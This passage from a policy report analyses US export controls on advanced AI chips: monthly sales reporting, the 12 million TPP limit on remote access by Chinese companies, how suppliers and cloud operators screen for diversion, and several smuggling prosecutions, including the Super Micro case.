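The second compulsory report is only weeks old and covers finished chips and servers. US-headquartered companies and their subsidiaries are exempt from the new licence requirement in Indonesia, Malaysia, Singapore, Thailand and Brazil on condition that the sale is reported, so an American cloud provider can keep equipping its data centre in Malaysia. Whoever exports, re-exports or transfers the chips must report the sale to BIS under a new section of the regulations, 743.10. According to Morrison Foerster's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (2026), the seller's side must file.

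Suppose the 64 servers go to a US cloud provider's Malaysian subsidiary instead of the six-month-old company. The required fields come from National Law Review's summary of the rule, but the entries are invented.

| Field | Entry for the 64 servers | What officials could do with it |
|---|---|---|
| Parties to the transaction and their ultimate parents | The server maker, the Malaysian subsidiary and its US parent | Check that the buyer really qualifies for the exemption |
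| Ultimate destination and any additional end users | A data centre in Johor, with no other end user | Group purchases by site and by user |
| Export Control Classification Number, to the paragraph | 4A090.a, the code for computers containing the most powerful class of controlled chip | Separate the most sensitive products from the rest |
| Product name and stock-keeping unit (SKU), the maker's code for a model | An eight-chip B200 server and its code | Identify the exact model |
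| TPP | About 36,000 per chip | Calculate the computing power, here about 18 million TPP in all |
| Quantity | 64 | Compare with import records and with the size of the building |
| Transaction date | 8 December 2026 | Notice bursts of buying |

The report is due by the first business day of the following month. The first, covering sales from 19 to 30 November 2026, was due on 1 December. Foundries have much longer to file their reports.

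These reports cover sales that are missing from the government's other records. A server that goes straight from a Taiwanese factory to Malaysia produces no US export filing, but it must appear in a monthly report if the buyer is using the exemption. BIS can also combine reports from different sellers. If three server makers each sell 150 B200s to the same user, each sees an order of about 5.4 million TPP. BIS would see a total of 16.2 million, enough for a data centre to exceed the 12 million limit on access for restricted-country companies if it rented them most of that capacity. If Malaysia shares the import and power figures it plans to collect from data centres, the two governments could compare what sellers say they delivered with what operators say they received.

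The monthly reports list each server's SKU, which every server of that model shares, but not its serial number. An inspector who finds a B200 server in Shenzhen could not match it to a line in a report and would have to ask the maker for its sales records. Like an export filing, a report also describes a past sale, not what is at a site today. If the cloud provider's subsidiary later lets a tenant from Beijing use the servers, the report remains accurate but does not show the tenant's use.

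The exemption depends on the buyer's headquarters or ultimate parent, so a smuggler has a reason to put a US company at the top of its ownership chain. The reports would still have to name that company, so an official could notice that a recently founded parent had bought 500 servers, but only if BIS has the staff or software to check. Avellar and Grunewald propose an online platform where companies would upload export documents and language models would help check them. This could reduce the amount officials have to read, but investigators would still have to follow up on the results.

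The exemption is also narrow. A Malaysian buyer without a US parent needs a licence, so BIS receives a licence application instead of monthly reports. A shipment to a country where AI chips still need no licence produces neither, unless another rule applies. Herbert Smith Freehills Kramer's *New US Export Controls Target Overseas Cloud Computing* (2026) adds that the exemption doesn't override other controls. A seller that files every monthly report on time still violates the rules if it knows that the data centre will exceed the limit on access for restricted-country companies. Data centres that serve those companies only with recommender systems have an exception, which requires a separate filing.

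For each monthly report, a supplier must trace the ultimate parent of every party, often through resellers. The completed reports list the supplier's orders by customer, model and date, information that would be valuable to competitors. US agencies keep export filings from the public partly for commercial reasons, and suppliers will want the same treatment for these reports.

### What a supplier gains and risks by reporting

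Whether a firm reports voluntarily depends on what it expects to happen afterwards. If a server maker has already refused an order from Malaysia, calling the US Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) takes an hour and brings little in return, since the sale is lost either way. The call might prompt BIS to warn rival sellers, which would at least stop a competitor from taking the business, but these warnings are private and the server maker may never learn whether BIS sent any.

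A firm has less incentive to report while it is still deciding whether to make a sale, which is when its information is most useful. Suppose the buyer has given plausible answers but a salesperson remains uneasy. The firm may accept the answers in good faith and ship without consulting BIS. If it calls, BIS may confirm the suspicion, and the firm would lose the sale and could no longer claim that it didn't know. A careful firm may call anyway, because shipping to a smuggler could cost it far more than one order. But its only legal benefit comes from avoiding the bad sale, which it could do without telling anyone.

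Past sales to a customer make reporting it even harder. If a server maker sold a company 64 servers a year ago and now receives a second order, again with installation declined, reporting the second order invites investigators to ask about the first, which had the same red flag. If the firm has records showing that it asked about the red flag and got a sensible answer, it has little to fear. Without such records, the report could start a case against the firm itself. Sellers that have supplied a smuggler know the most about it but may expose themselves by reporting it, so voluntary reports probably come disproportionately from firms that have had the least contact with smugglers.

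BIS tries to offset this fear by giving firms credit for answering a Project Guardian request, which counts in their favour even in a later case over unrelated conduct. The guidance doesn't state how much the credit is worth. It is worth nothing to a firm that never expects a penalty. It is more attractive to a firm that does expect one, unless the case would concern the customer the firm is thinking of reporting. The credit works best for a large exporter with thousands of transactions, which can assume that BIS will someday find fault with one of them and has no particular reason to worry about the customer it would be reporting.

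Self-disclosure makes the same problem worse, because the firm reports a violation that officials may not know about. In November 2026, BIS urged a large group of firms to self-disclose. According to WilmerHale, it wrote that companies "should submit a voluntary self-disclosure" if they had violated the 2023 rule. BIS says the rule always covered chips whose purchaser or main remote user was a restricted-country company. Morrison Foerster calls BIS's assertions about past deployments contestable, so a firm that discloses may be conceding a reading of the law that it could have fought.

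Staying silent about past sales became riskier for suppliers at the same time, because some of their customers must now apply to BIS for licences. According to Herbert Smith Freehills Kramer, data centres that already supplied restricted-country companies with significant computing power need a licence by 17 February 2027 to continue. Their applications will presumably show BIS whom they serve, and BIS would likely then ask where the chips came from. A server maker that sold to such a data centre in 2024 might therefore prefer to contact BIS before its customer does.

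### Proposals to widen reporting

In 2025, the Center for a New American Security proposed a broader transaction report, described in Export Compliance Daily's *BIS Needs New AI Chip Notification Requirement, Whistleblower Program, Researchers Say*. Companies would notify BIS of any change of location or ownership that involved a foreign place or entity and more than 100 items classified under 4A090, which covers computers and components that contain controlled chips. They would have a month from the start of the transaction to do so, and BIS would keep the notices in a database.

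The proposal would cover every foreign country and reach resales between foreign companies, which known schemes often use and BIS otherwise struggles to see. But if a server counts as one item, the hypothetical order for 64 servers would fall below the reporting minimum, despite containing 512 chips. A smuggler could also split larger orders to stay below it. National Law Review's summary of the monthly reports that BIS created in November 2026 mentions no such minimum, although those reports cover far fewer buyers. A minimum based on the total TPP of a buyer's orders over several months would be harder to avoid than one based on the number of items.

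Erich Grunewald and Tim Fist also suggested voluntary steps. Chip companies would regularly audit their distributors' sales data, let employees report smuggling anonymously, and share their plans confidentially with BIS and congressional committees. The audits could give chip designers information about small resellers they can't otherwise see. Grunewald and Fist acknowledged that the extra checks would be expensive but argued that companies with such rapid revenue growth could afford them.

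They also wanted Congress to pay whistleblowers. Employees often know what their employer would rather not report, and they don't share its fear of penalties. Their model was the US Securities and Exchange Commission, which awards informants between 10% and 30% of a penalty. They recommended letting private people sue violators on the government's behalf, as the False Claims Act allows for fraud against the government. According to Export Compliance Daily, such suits made up about 70% of cases under that act in 2022 and about 90% of the $2.2 billion recovered.

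Those figures may overstate how well whistleblower payments would work for chips. Companies that defraud the government usually hold contracts with it and have money to pay, whereas a Malaysian shell company may have no assets by the time anyone fines it, leaving nothing to share with the whistleblower. Payments are more likely to motivate people inside a large manufacturer or distributor to report. The alleged Super Micro scheme involved an executive and another senior employee. In a case like that, colleagues might notice something and the company could pay a large fine.

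The Stop Stealing Our Chips Act, which Senators Mike Rounds and Mark Warner introduced in 2025, would set up a programme at BIS to pay whistleblowers. Under Senator Tom Cotton's version of the Chip Security Act, another 2025 bill, a firm with a licence or other authorisation to export controlled chips would have to tell BIS promptly if it obtained credible information that a chip was somewhere other than its declared location, had gone to a different user, or had been the target of tampering. Firms are not currently required to report suspected diversion after a sale.

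Criticism has focused on the bill's other main provision, which would require chips to be able to verify their location. In March 2026, SIA (2026) opposed mandates for "new, untested, and potentially infeasible on-chip mechanisms" and warned that rushing them into law could damage trust in American chips. That objection does not apply to the reporting duty, which needs no new hardware, although firms would have less to report without such hardware. Bills that the outgoing Congress does not pass lapse in early January 2027, and their sponsors would have to reintroduce them.

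Neither bill would make a seller report an order that it had refused. Such a duty would be hard to write. If it applied whenever a red flag appeared, sellers would have to report most new AI data centres. Limiting it to orders that a seller refused because it could not resolve a red flag would produce fewer and more informative reports. Some sellers would then let a quotation expire instead of refusing, so the duty would probably also have to cover orders that the seller allowed to lapse after asking questions about the buyer.

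## What cloud providers can see and must find out

A Chinese company barred from buying AI chips can rent time on them instead. The servers don't move, so renting creates no new order, waybill or export filing for sellers and customs officers to check. An operator can also reassign servers from one tenant to another within a day, so an inspection that finds a lawful tenant can soon be out of date. A tenant can also rent its capacity out again, in which case the operator has a record of one customer but doesn't know how many others are using its servers.

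Until recently, many firms thought such rentals were legal. According to National Law Review's *BIS Buys a New Toaster* (2026), Malaysia, Singapore, Indonesia and Thailand became leading importers of advanced AI chips as BIS tightened restrictions on chip sales to China, and data centres in the region sold computing power to Chinese customers. On this account, companies had less reason to smuggle chips that they could apparently rent legally, although Epoch AI's estimate suggests that many Chinese buyers wanted the hardware anyway.

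### The limit of 12 million TPP

Section 744.24 of the export regulations, the first US control written specifically for rented AI computing, sets the 12 million TPP limit on access for restricted-country companies. A supplier needs a licence to export, re-export or transfer controlled AI chips to a foreign data centre that it knows exceeds the limit or will exceed it. BIS reviews applications case by case.

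BIS doesn't convert the limit into hardware, but National Law Review does.

| Hardware | Approximate TPP per unit | Units needed to exceed the limit |
|---|---|---|
| Nvidia H100 or H200 | 15,832 | 758 chips, or 95 eight-chip servers |
| AMD MI325X | 20,919 | 574 chips |
| Nvidia B200 | 36,000 | 334 chips |
| Nvidia B300 | 54,000 | 223 chips |
| Rack of 72 B200s | 2,592,000 | 5 racks |
| Rack of 72 B300s | 3,888,000 | 4 racks |

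The limit stays the same as chips improve, so a tenant needs fewer chips to reach it with each generation. The AI Diffusion Rule would have let a customer receive 26.9 million TPP a year without a licence, more than twice the limit, but that allowance applied to shipments, not to access.

TPP measures speed, so the limit apparently takes no account of how long a rental lasts. A Chinese tenant that used 700 H100s around the clock for a year would get about 6.1 million chip-hours and stay below the limit. A tenant that used 800 H100s for a week would exceed the limit with only about 134,000 chip-hours. The limit is therefore easy to check against a contract, but it is a poor measure of how much training a tenant can do.

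According to WilmerHale, the limit applies to the combined access an operator gives all companies within the rule's scope, so two unrelated Beijing firms with 400 H100s each would put the operator over it. Operators also can't avoid the limit by dividing a contract between buildings, because it applies across "linked data centres". Morrison Foerster explains that these are sites whose networks let them pool their computing and run as one system, even if they are connected only digitally.

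A tenant could still rent 700 H100s from each of three unrelated operators. Each operator would provide about 11.1 million TPP, just under the limit, without knowing about the others. The definition of linked data centres is based on how the sites work together, so a tenant that joined the three clusters for a single training run might arguably create a linked data centre without any of the operators knowing.

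Smaller operators must also consider an older control, section 744.23. BIS also applies this 2023 rule to a data centre's main remote user if a restricted-country company uses more than half the total computing power. If a data centre with 200 H100s rents 120 of them to a company from Shenzhen, the company uses only 1.9 million TPP but 60% of the site's capacity, so BIS would apply the older control. A data centre with 10,000 H100s that rents 800 to the same company provides only 8% of its capacity, but exceeds the new limit. An operator therefore needs to know both the total computing power that restricted-country tenants use and their share of its capacity.

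### Tenants who act for someone else

The limit covers direct and indirect access "to or for" a restricted-country company. According to Holland & Knight, BIS applies it even when a data centre's customer is unrestricted, if that customer trains models for a restricted-country company, takes part in such training or provides the company with models. The limit therefore covers access by a Singaporean firm that trains a model for a client in Beijing, even if the client never logs in.

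The requirement also applies after the sale. BIS treats a change from a permitted use to a prohibited one as a "transfer (in-country)", its term for a change of end use or end user within a foreign country. An operator that starts serving Chinese tenants above the limit may therefore need a licence even though no chip has moved, and even if the operator had no part in importing the chips. Suppliers that ship without a licence must tell the recipient about this, as Jones Day explains, which makes it harder for an operator to claim later that it did not know.

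Section 744.24 doesn't cover data centres inside the United States, because the chips there have not left the country. It therefore doesn't stop a Chinese company from renting 2,000 H100s in Virginia. WilmerHale notes that American companies' data centres abroad have no corresponding exception.

### What sellers must ask data centres

BIS relies on sellers to find out who rents the chips, because sellers can refuse to supply the data centre operator. A seller must now ask a data centre about its customer checks, which have to cover whether persons from Macau or an arms-embargoed country directly or indirectly own or control any customer.

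That question is broader than the licence test, which depends on where a company or its ultimate parent has its headquarters. A Malaysian tenant with a 20% Chinese shareholder would have to be identified in the checks, but would not count towards the 12 million TPP unless it was working for a restricted-country company. National Law Review reports that BIS wanted to stop companies from avoiding the rule through "corporate restructurings or spinoffs". A Chinese group could otherwise sell most of its shares in a Singapore subsidiary, keep control of it by contract, and present it as independent.

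BIS's 2025 guidance already listed a data centre's failure to answer questions as a red flag. Since November 2026, the seller is also presumed to have knowledge unless it can resolve that red flag. Operators therefore have a stronger reason to answer, though not necessarily to answer truthfully.

The tenant tells the operator who its owners are, the operator tells the server maker, and the server maker keeps the record in case BIS demands it. A server maker in California can do little to check a list of tenants in Johor. The operator may not want to share the list, since the server maker also supplies the operator's competitors, and local laws may restrict what the operator can disclose. The server maker may therefore be unable to tell an honest operator that protects its customers' names from one that is hiding a Chinese tenant.

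### Existing services and recommender systems

BIS receives information about tenants directly through two kinds of filing. One is a licence application. Data centres that already give restricted-country companies "significant" computing power need the licence by 17 February 2027, 90 days after the rule took effect. "Significant" seems to mean the 12 million limit, but WilmerHale points out that BIS doesn't define the word here or identify the prohibition that the licence would lift. According to BIS, operators that continue without a licence will "face future export restrictions".

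This threat could work against a Malaysian company that BIS might struggle to fine, because the company will want the next generation of chips. But an operator can reduce its Chinese tenants' access to just below the limit before the deadline. It would then have no reason to apply under this provision, and BIS might never learn whom it had served.

The other is the filing required for the commercial recommender system exception. The exception covers only systems "exclusively designed and exclusively used" to rank, filter or suggest products, services or content. Legal 500's *Why BIS’s New Remote-access Rule Turns Cloud Architecture Into An Export-control Issue* (2026) adds that systems incorporating generative models don't qualify. BIS has posted instructions for the filing on its website.

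The chips that rank videos can also train a language model. Suppose a Chinese retailer rents 1,500 H100s, runs its recommender on them by day and trains a chatbot at night. The retailer would no longer qualify for the exclusion, but the operator would see the same customer, invoice and servers as before. BIS can use the filing to identify which arrangements to ask about, but it cannot confirm that the chips are used "exclusively" for the excluded purpose unless somebody examines what they are doing.

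### What an operator can observe

Legal 500 lists questions that an operator should now answer, including who ultimately benefits from the computing, whether an intermediary is acting for a restricted company, and whether a permitted use has changed. The evidence comes partly from sign-up and partly from running the service.

| What the operator sees | What it can suggest | What it leaves open |
|---|---|---|
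| Ownership papers | The tenant's headquarters and ultimate parent | Whom the tenant works for, and whether the named owner is a stand-in |
| Payments | Money from China, or from a company with no stated role | Where the payer got the money |
| Size and duration of the rental | Access above the limit, or a block of chips suited to training a large model | Whose model it is |
| Links between accounts | One user behind several tenants, if they share contacts, bank details or login keys | Whether they merely share a contractor |
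| Login locations | Staff working from China | Users who connect through a server in another country |
| Power use and network traffic | Hundreds of chips working together for weeks, as in a large training run | What the model is for and who will receive it |

Operators already keep many of these records, so most of the work is comparing them. A bank transfer from Hong Kong is weak evidence of diversion by itself, but it is stronger evidence if the tenant has no staff, signed its lease last week and rents exactly 750 H100s.

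An operator can't tell whether a tenant is training its own model or a client's without inspecting the workload. Even inspection might not reveal this, since the code and training data need not name the client. Inspection is also harder when a tenant rents whole servers, because the tenant usually controls the software on them. Customers pay for confidentiality, so an operator that insisted on reading their files would probably lose many honest customers, including some that handle medical or financial data.

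### A Singapore reseller with a hidden client

Suppose a Singapore company rents 1,024 H100s from an operator in Johor for six months. Two Singaporeans own the company, and it pays from a local bank account. It says that it resells computing power to start-ups in the region, but its only client is a Beijing developer that wants to train a large model. The rental provides about 16.2 million TPP, which exceeds the limit.

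The ownership checks find nothing wrong. The operator consults the company register, which correctly names the Singaporeans as owners, and tells its server supplier that it has no Chinese-owned customers. That is true, because the Beijing developer is the reseller's customer. The supplier files the answer and ships more servers. The restriction covers indirect users, but the ownership information BIS tells sellers to obtain is about the data centre's own customers.

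A careful operator would ask who the reseller's customers are. An honest reseller might refuse to answer because the operator could then sell to those customers directly. A dishonest one could name three real start-ups and produce contracts with them. But the operator may notice in its own records that all 1,024 chips have been working as a single cluster for five weeks, which is unlikely if several start-ups are running separate projects. This is probably the best clue in the case, and the operator can find it without reading any of the tenant's files.

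The clue doesn't identify Beijing, since a Japanese laboratory could produce the same pattern. The operator would have a reason to ask again, and ignoring the inconsistency could count against it later. If the developer had used two resellers with 512 chips each, each rental would provide about 8.1 million TPP. The operator would have to discover that both served Chinese clients to know it was over the limit.

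The reseller knows all the relevant facts, but its legal duty is less clear than the operator's. BIS writes that the "owner, operator of the overseas data center, or other party making the transfer" needs the licence when the use changes. A reseller that owns no chips might be such an "other party", or it might be just a customer. The operator needs a licence only if it has knowledge, as BIS defines it, of the Beijing client.

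Officials might be able to supply the missing fact. A bank report of payments from Beijing to the reseller, or a warning that named the reseller, would give the operator grounds to demand an explanation or end the contract. The operator could tell officials when the rental began, how many chips it involved and how the tenant used them. If the operator ended the contract without telling officials, the reseller could take its client to another data centre.

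### Earlier attempts to identify tenants

In January 2024, the Commerce Department proposed a rule that would have required US cloud providers to verify the identity of their foreign customers and to make their foreign resellers do the same. Providers would also have had to report directly to the government when foreign customers trained large AI models that could help with cyberattacks. Rhodium Group's *Shut Out* described the measures for cloud providers as a work in progress, aimed in part at keeping Chinese entities from training large models in data centres with high-end chips.

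In January 2025, before the department had issued a final rule, President Trump revoked one of the executive orders behind the proposal. Harrell (2025) still described the requirements as a draft. The proposal covered American providers, including their data centres in the United States, which section 744.24 leaves out. A provider with no American parent, like the operator in Johor, would have been subject to the requirements only if it resold an American provider's services.

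In a May 2025 policy statement, BIS (2025) instead warned sellers about cloud providers that train models for Chinese weapons programmes or military intelligence. The warning also covered chips that a provider already had and Americans who supported such training. BIS added that it might put foreign companies on the Entity List for this kind of work even if they had broken no rule.

The warning applied only if an operator knew that a model was meant for a military intelligence agency, which it rarely would, because a tenant with that purpose would be unlikely to disclose it. The warning also covered only training, so it did not apply to tenants that only ran finished models. Section 744.24 removes both conditions. An operator now needs to know where its tenants come from and how much computing power they use, which is far easier to find out than what a model will do.

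In January 2026, BIS also made checks on cloud customers a condition of some licences to export chips to China. The rule (Federal Register, 2026) requires the recipient to use "rigorous Know Your Customer (KYC) procedures" to prevent unauthorised remote access. BIS had more direct leverage here because it could refuse the licence, but the condition did not apply to data centres that needed no licence.

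Congress has considered giving BIS explicit power over rented computing. Representative Michael Lawler introduced the Remote Access Security Act in April 2025, according to congress.wiki's *Remote Access Security Act*, and the House passed it on 12 January 2026. Latham & Watkins' *What the Remote Access Security Act Means for Export Controls Compliance Programs* (2026) says it would let BIS regulate foreign persons' access to items covered by the export rules through the internet or cloud services. Those rules generally cover items inside the United States, so the bill could apparently apply to the American data centres that section 744.24 omits.

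The Senate sent the House bill to its banking committee. Mondaq's *House Passes Remote Access Security Act* names two Republicans, David McCormick and Tom Cotton, and two Democrats, Ron Wyden and Chris Coons, as backers of the Senate version. Neither version has become law, and both will lapse when the outgoing Congress ends unless it acts first.

### Whether BIS can regulate computing as a service

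BIS issued section 744.24 without the power the bill would have given it, so lawyers disagree about whether the agency can enforce the whole section. US export law gives BIS control over goods, software and technology that leave the country or change hands abroad. In January 2009, BIS advised that computing services fell outside its rules because the provider "is not shipping or transmitting any commodity, software, or technology to the user". It reaffirmed that position in 2014, according to Legal 500's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule On Remote Access To Supercomputing Capabilities* (2026).

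WilmerHale also sees a problem in BIS's support for the Remote Access Security Act, which suggests that the agency thought it needed new authority. The outgoing Congress also described the bill as expanding BIS's powers. On this view, BIS has used regulation to give itself a power that Congress considered and has not granted.

BIS calls the new control a "logical extension of existing controls". The licence applies to the chips, and BIS already restricts exports of otherwise permitted goods when the seller knows the buyer will use them for a prohibited purpose, such as making weapons. Renting to Chinese companies above a set limit would be another prohibited purpose. BIS's support for a bill also doesn't prove it lacked the power, because agencies sometimes want Congress to settle a question they expect to win in court. Legal 500 concludes that the rule narrows the earlier advice considerably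 but doesn't entirely overturn it.

BIS's legal case seems strongest when a seller exports new chips knowing that the data centre will put them to a prohibited use by serving Chinese tenants above the limit. Its case is weaker when an operator has had the chips for two years and signs a new tenant. The chips stay where they are and the same company runs them, so BIS must argue that a change of tenant is a transfer of the chip. Its case for the 90-day deadline on existing services is weaker still, since some operators would need a licence to continue what they already do.

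The duty to ask data centres about their customers is a condition of selling new chips, so it could survive even if a court rejected the licence requirement for existing tenants. Such a ruling might have to wait for a penalty case, because the Export Control Reform Act of 2018 exempts BIS from the usual procedure for challenging agency rules in court. Operators that depend on American chips may comply anyway, since BIS might refuse to license their next order even if they won.

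It is also unclear who will apply the rule. When announcing it, BIS (2026) described it as "written by and at the direction of" the Treasury Department and the National Security Council, the president's security staff. In *US curbs China's remote access to AI chips in overseas data centres*, Stan (2026) quotes a fellow at the Council on Foreign Relations, a think tank, as saying, "I have never seen a BIS rule that was not written by BIS." WilmerHale takes the wording as evidence that agencies disagreed about whether to issue the rule. BIS must still process the licence applications and recommender filings, and decide how much information a data centre has to provide about its tenants. Firms can comment on the rule until 19 January 2027.

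## Whether warnings and reports detect diversion: the logic and the known cases

Warnings and reports can miss diverted orders or flag legitimate ones. The catch rate is the share of diverted orders that somebody flags, and precision is the share of flags that are correct. A supplier could catch every diverted order by flagging all orders, but most of its flags would be wrong. Flagging only buyers who admit to diversion would avoid those false flags but miss almost all diverted orders.

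### Why a good screen raises mostly false alarms

Suppose, using invented numbers, that suppliers receive 10,000 orders for controlled AI chips, 100 of them from buyers who intend to divert the chips. The suppliers' screen for red flags picks out 80% of the diverting orders and 10% of the honest ones. That gives 80 correct flags and 990 wrong ones, so about 7% of the flags are correct. Most flags are wrong, even though the screen is eight times as likely to flag a diverting order as an honest one, because honest orders outnumber diverting ones by 99 to one.

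The government has a list of suspect buyers that names half of the smugglers and 0.5% of the honest buyers. There are two ways to combine this list with the orders.

| Which orders count as flagged | Smugglers flagged, of 100 | Honest buyers flagged, of 9,900 | Catch rate | Precision |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Those the screen flags | 80 | 990 | 80% | 7% |
| Those on the government list | 50 | about 50 | 50% | 50% |
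| Those flagged by both | 40 | about 5 | 40% | 89% |
| Those flagged by either | 90 | about 1,035 | 90% | 8% |

Which combination is better depends on the response. A flag from either source is enough reason to question the buyer. Asking the roughly 1,125 flagged buyers for a lease and an electricity contract takes staff time but loses few honest customers. Refusing them all would turn away more than a thousand honest buyers to stop 90 smugglers. Refusing only the orders that both sources flag would turn away about five honest buyers and stop 40 smugglers. Ten smugglers appear in neither side's records, so sharing information would not help catch them.

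The share of flags that are correct also depends on how common diversion is. If 1,000 of the 10,000 orders were diversions, 47% of the screen's flags would be correct. If only ten were, fewer than 1% would be. The same red flags are therefore more useful when a supplier applies them to a group in which diversion is common, such as new resellers in a known transit country, than to all its customers.

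### When the two flags are not independent

The combined figures assume that the screen and the list are independent. Smugglers the screen misses must be as likely to be on the list as those it catches, and honest buyers the screen wrongly flags must be no more likely to be on the list than other honest buyers. Both assumptions could easily be wrong.

Suppose a supplier's screen flags 80 of 100 smugglers and a government list names 50. Officials and suppliers may notice the same careless smugglers. If all 50 on the list were among the 80 that the screen flags, adding the list would leave the catch rate at 80%. But intelligence agencies might find the careful smugglers whose paperwork is in order. If the list included all 20 that the screen misses, the two together would catch all 100. The value of a government list to a supplier therefore depends less on its length than on whether it names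 buyers who look fine on paper.

Overlapping mistakes do more damage to precision. A new company with an obscure owner and money from Hong Kong can look suspicious to a salesperson and an intelligence analyst for the same reasons. If the screen also flagged all of the roughly 50 honest buyers on the list, precision would be 45% instead of 89%, because only 40 of about 90 double flags would be right.

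A supplier is most likely to mistake a government warning for independent evidence if officials listed the buyer because that supplier reported it. The warning then repeats the supplier's own suspicion, and the supplier may refuse the order because it believes two sources agree. Officials could reduce this risk by telling the supplier whether their information came from the industry, even if they cannot name the source.

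### What the cases can be used for

Nobody can calculate either measure for real warnings, because the number of diverted orders is unknown and officials don't publish the flags that turned out to be wrong. But for some schemes, court papers and official statements contain enough to work out who noticed first and how much had been diverted by then.

The Department of Justice (2026) counts 17 defendants in six investigations of semiconductor smuggling under the Trump administration. It doesn't name the six, but the last six cases in the table have 17 defendants, counting a Houston company that pleaded guilty. Except where someone has pleaded guilty, the accounts of these cases are prosecutors' allegations.

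| Case | Who noticed first | What passed between firms and government | Time taken | Already shipped |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| TSMC chips in a Huawei product, 2024 | A firm that takes chips apart | TSMC told the Commerce Department, which then restricted its shipments | Weeks from the discovery to the restriction | More than 2 million dies |
| Server spot checks, late 2024 | Not public | The department questioned Nvidia, which asked server makers to check customers | No published result | Not known |
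| Orders through Thailand, charges in March 2026 | The server maker, then the chip manufacturer | No report is public | 26 months from the first doubts to charges | Nothing from the two orders |
| Super Micro, charges in March 2026 | The company's compliance staff | No report from the company is public; the Commerce Department inspected the buyer's warehouse | 29 months from the start of the scheme to charges | Up to $2.5 billion |
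| Operation Gatekeeper, December 2025 | Not public | A logistics firm gave agents an interview, photographs and delivery orders | 3 days from the interview to detention of the goods | Part of $160 million; agents detained about $30 million |
| Earthmade Computer, October 2026 | Not public | Manufacturers received false end-user papers | Two to three years from the sales to the indictment | More than $300 million |
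| Janford Realtor, November 2025 | Not public | No report is public | 26 months from the start of the scheme to charges | About 400 A100 chips |
| ALX Solutions, August 2025 | Possibly BIS, through an end-use check | The company failed the check | 34 months from the start of the scheme to charges | Total not public |

### Chips that turned up in China first

In October 2024, TechInsights, a Canadian firm that takes chips apart to study them, found a TSMC-made part in Huawei's Ascend 910B, an AI chip. Huawei has been on the Entity List since 2019, and TSMC said it had not supplied the company since 2020. Reuters reported that TechInsights told TSMC about the part and TSMC told the Commerce Department. TSMC stopped shipping to Sophgo, a Chinese chip designer whose order matched the part. Sophgo denied any business relationship with Huawei.

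Officials acted quickly once they had the report. In November, BIS sent TSMC an is-informed letter restricting shipments of certain advanced AI chips to China, and in January 2025 it put Sophgo on the Entity List and introduced the presumption that now binds foundries. But Gregory Allen, citing government officials, later wrote for the Center for Strategic and International Studies that TSMC had already made more than two million of the Ascend dies, the pieces of silicon that the chips are built around. A teardown is strong evidence, but it is possible only after the chips are in a product on the market, so TSMC's report could help prevent diversion through future orders but couldn't recover the dies already made.

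The spot checks also began with chips that had already reached China. In December 2024, The Information reported that the Commerce Department had asked Nvidia how the chips got there, and that Nvidia had asked Super Micro and Dell to check their customers in Southeast Asia. The request passed through two layers of companies to reach the buyers, and the server makers were checking their own customers. Nobody has published the results.

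Later events give some reason to doubt that the checks worked. Prosecutors say the busiest known weeks of the Super Micro scheme came in late April and May 2025, about four months after the reported request. Super Micro may not have checked the front company, in which case the checks need better targeting, or the company may have passed, in which case they need better inspectors.

### Suspicions inside the supplier

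Suppliers' own staff stopped the orders placed through Thailand. According to the Department of Justice's *Chinese National and Two U.S. Citizens Charged with Conspiring*, a man claiming to represent a Thai company ordered 750 servers, 600 of them containing controlled AI chips, from a Californian hardware company in October 2023 for about $170 million. He signed a certificate that the servers weren't going to China and later paid more than $20 million towards them.

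He gave himself away in January 2024 by asking the hardware company to copy two associates into an email discussion of its compliance review, not through the certificate. The company noticed that one associate's firm was Chinese and found it "odd" that nobody from the Thai company was included. The chip manufacturer then tried and failed to verify the end user in Thailand, and the sale fell through.

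In April 2024, the same man approached the same hardware company on behalf of a second Thai company and asked for another 500 servers with controlled chips. That order failed too. Between the two orders, one of his associates had drafted a message seeking new partners who could pass chips on to Chinese customers. Prosecutors, who filed charges in March 2026, have not said whether either supplier told officials about the first order. If neither did, BIS had no reason to warn the next supplier that the group approached.

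The suppliers' screening caught both diverting orders in this case. That is encouraging evidence of what an ordinary compliance review can do, but the defendants were unusually careless, and the case is public partly because investigators obtained text messages in which the defendants discussed China.

The Super Micro case suggests that catching a suspicious order isn't enough to stop diversion. Nonproarchive's *How prosecutors allege Supermicro-linked employees and associates diverted AI servers to China* (2026) summarises the indictment. As the front company bought more, Super Micro's compliance team placed holds on shipments and began audits. Prosecutors say Yih-Shyan Liaw, a co-founder and board member, and Ruei-Tsang Chang, who ran the Taiwan office, had the holds removed, arranged for a "friendly" auditor and helped produce false leases to make it appear that the buyer had room for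 the servers.

The compliance team was apparently right, but people it did not suspect had the power to overrule it. A report to BIS would have prevented them from suppressing the team's suspicion. A narrow reporting duty could do the same by requiring suppliers to report any hold they lift on a large order of controlled chips and to name the person who lifted it.

The front company bought about $2.5 billion of servers in 2024 and 2025, according to the Department of Justice's *Three Charged with Conspiring to Unlawfully Divert Cutting Edge U.S. Artificial Intelligence*, and at least $510 million worth went to China between late April and mid-May 2025. Super Micro audited the buyer's warehouse about three months later, in August, and the Commerce Department inspected it in December. Prosecutors say the defendants and their associates had staged non-working replicas both times. Super Micro's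 auditors recorded 2,107 servers, according to EconoTimes' *Five U.S. Cases Trace Alleged Routes for Nvidia Equipment to China* (2026).

Counting boxes in a warehouse was a poor test. Avellar and Grunewald rate on-site inspections as highly effective and checks of export documents as weak, but they add that inspectors should test whether the equipment runs, look for tampering with its labels and verify the credentials of the people showing them round. An even simpler check was whether the buyer had enough electricity to run the servers. At about $280,000 for an eight-chip H100 server, the price in the Earthmade case, $2.5 billion would buy almost 9,000 servers, which would draw roughly 90 megawatts when running. The local electricity company would know whether the buyer had a connection that large, and the buyer could not forge the electricity company's own records. A supplier in California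 is not entitled to those records, but a partner government might be.

Ting-Wei Sun, a contractor in the scheme, pleaded guilty in October 2026, according to AsiaOne's *Super Micro contractor pleads guilty in scheme to divert AI servers* (2026). EconoTimes reports that he must testify if prosecutors ask. His plea supports the central claim that the servers were going to China. However, Liaw has pleaded not guilty and is due in court in May 2027, and Chang remains at large. Super Micro is not a defendant and says it was a victim of deception.

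A supplier can also cooperate more with one government than with another. In November 2026, Singapore's Home Affairs Ministry complained that Super Micro had given only limited help to the ministry's investigation. The company replied that it had been responsive to Singapore and had cooperated fully with US and Taiwanese officials, according to Mint's *What to know about Super Micro Computer*.

### Two halves of the evidence in Operation Gatekeeper

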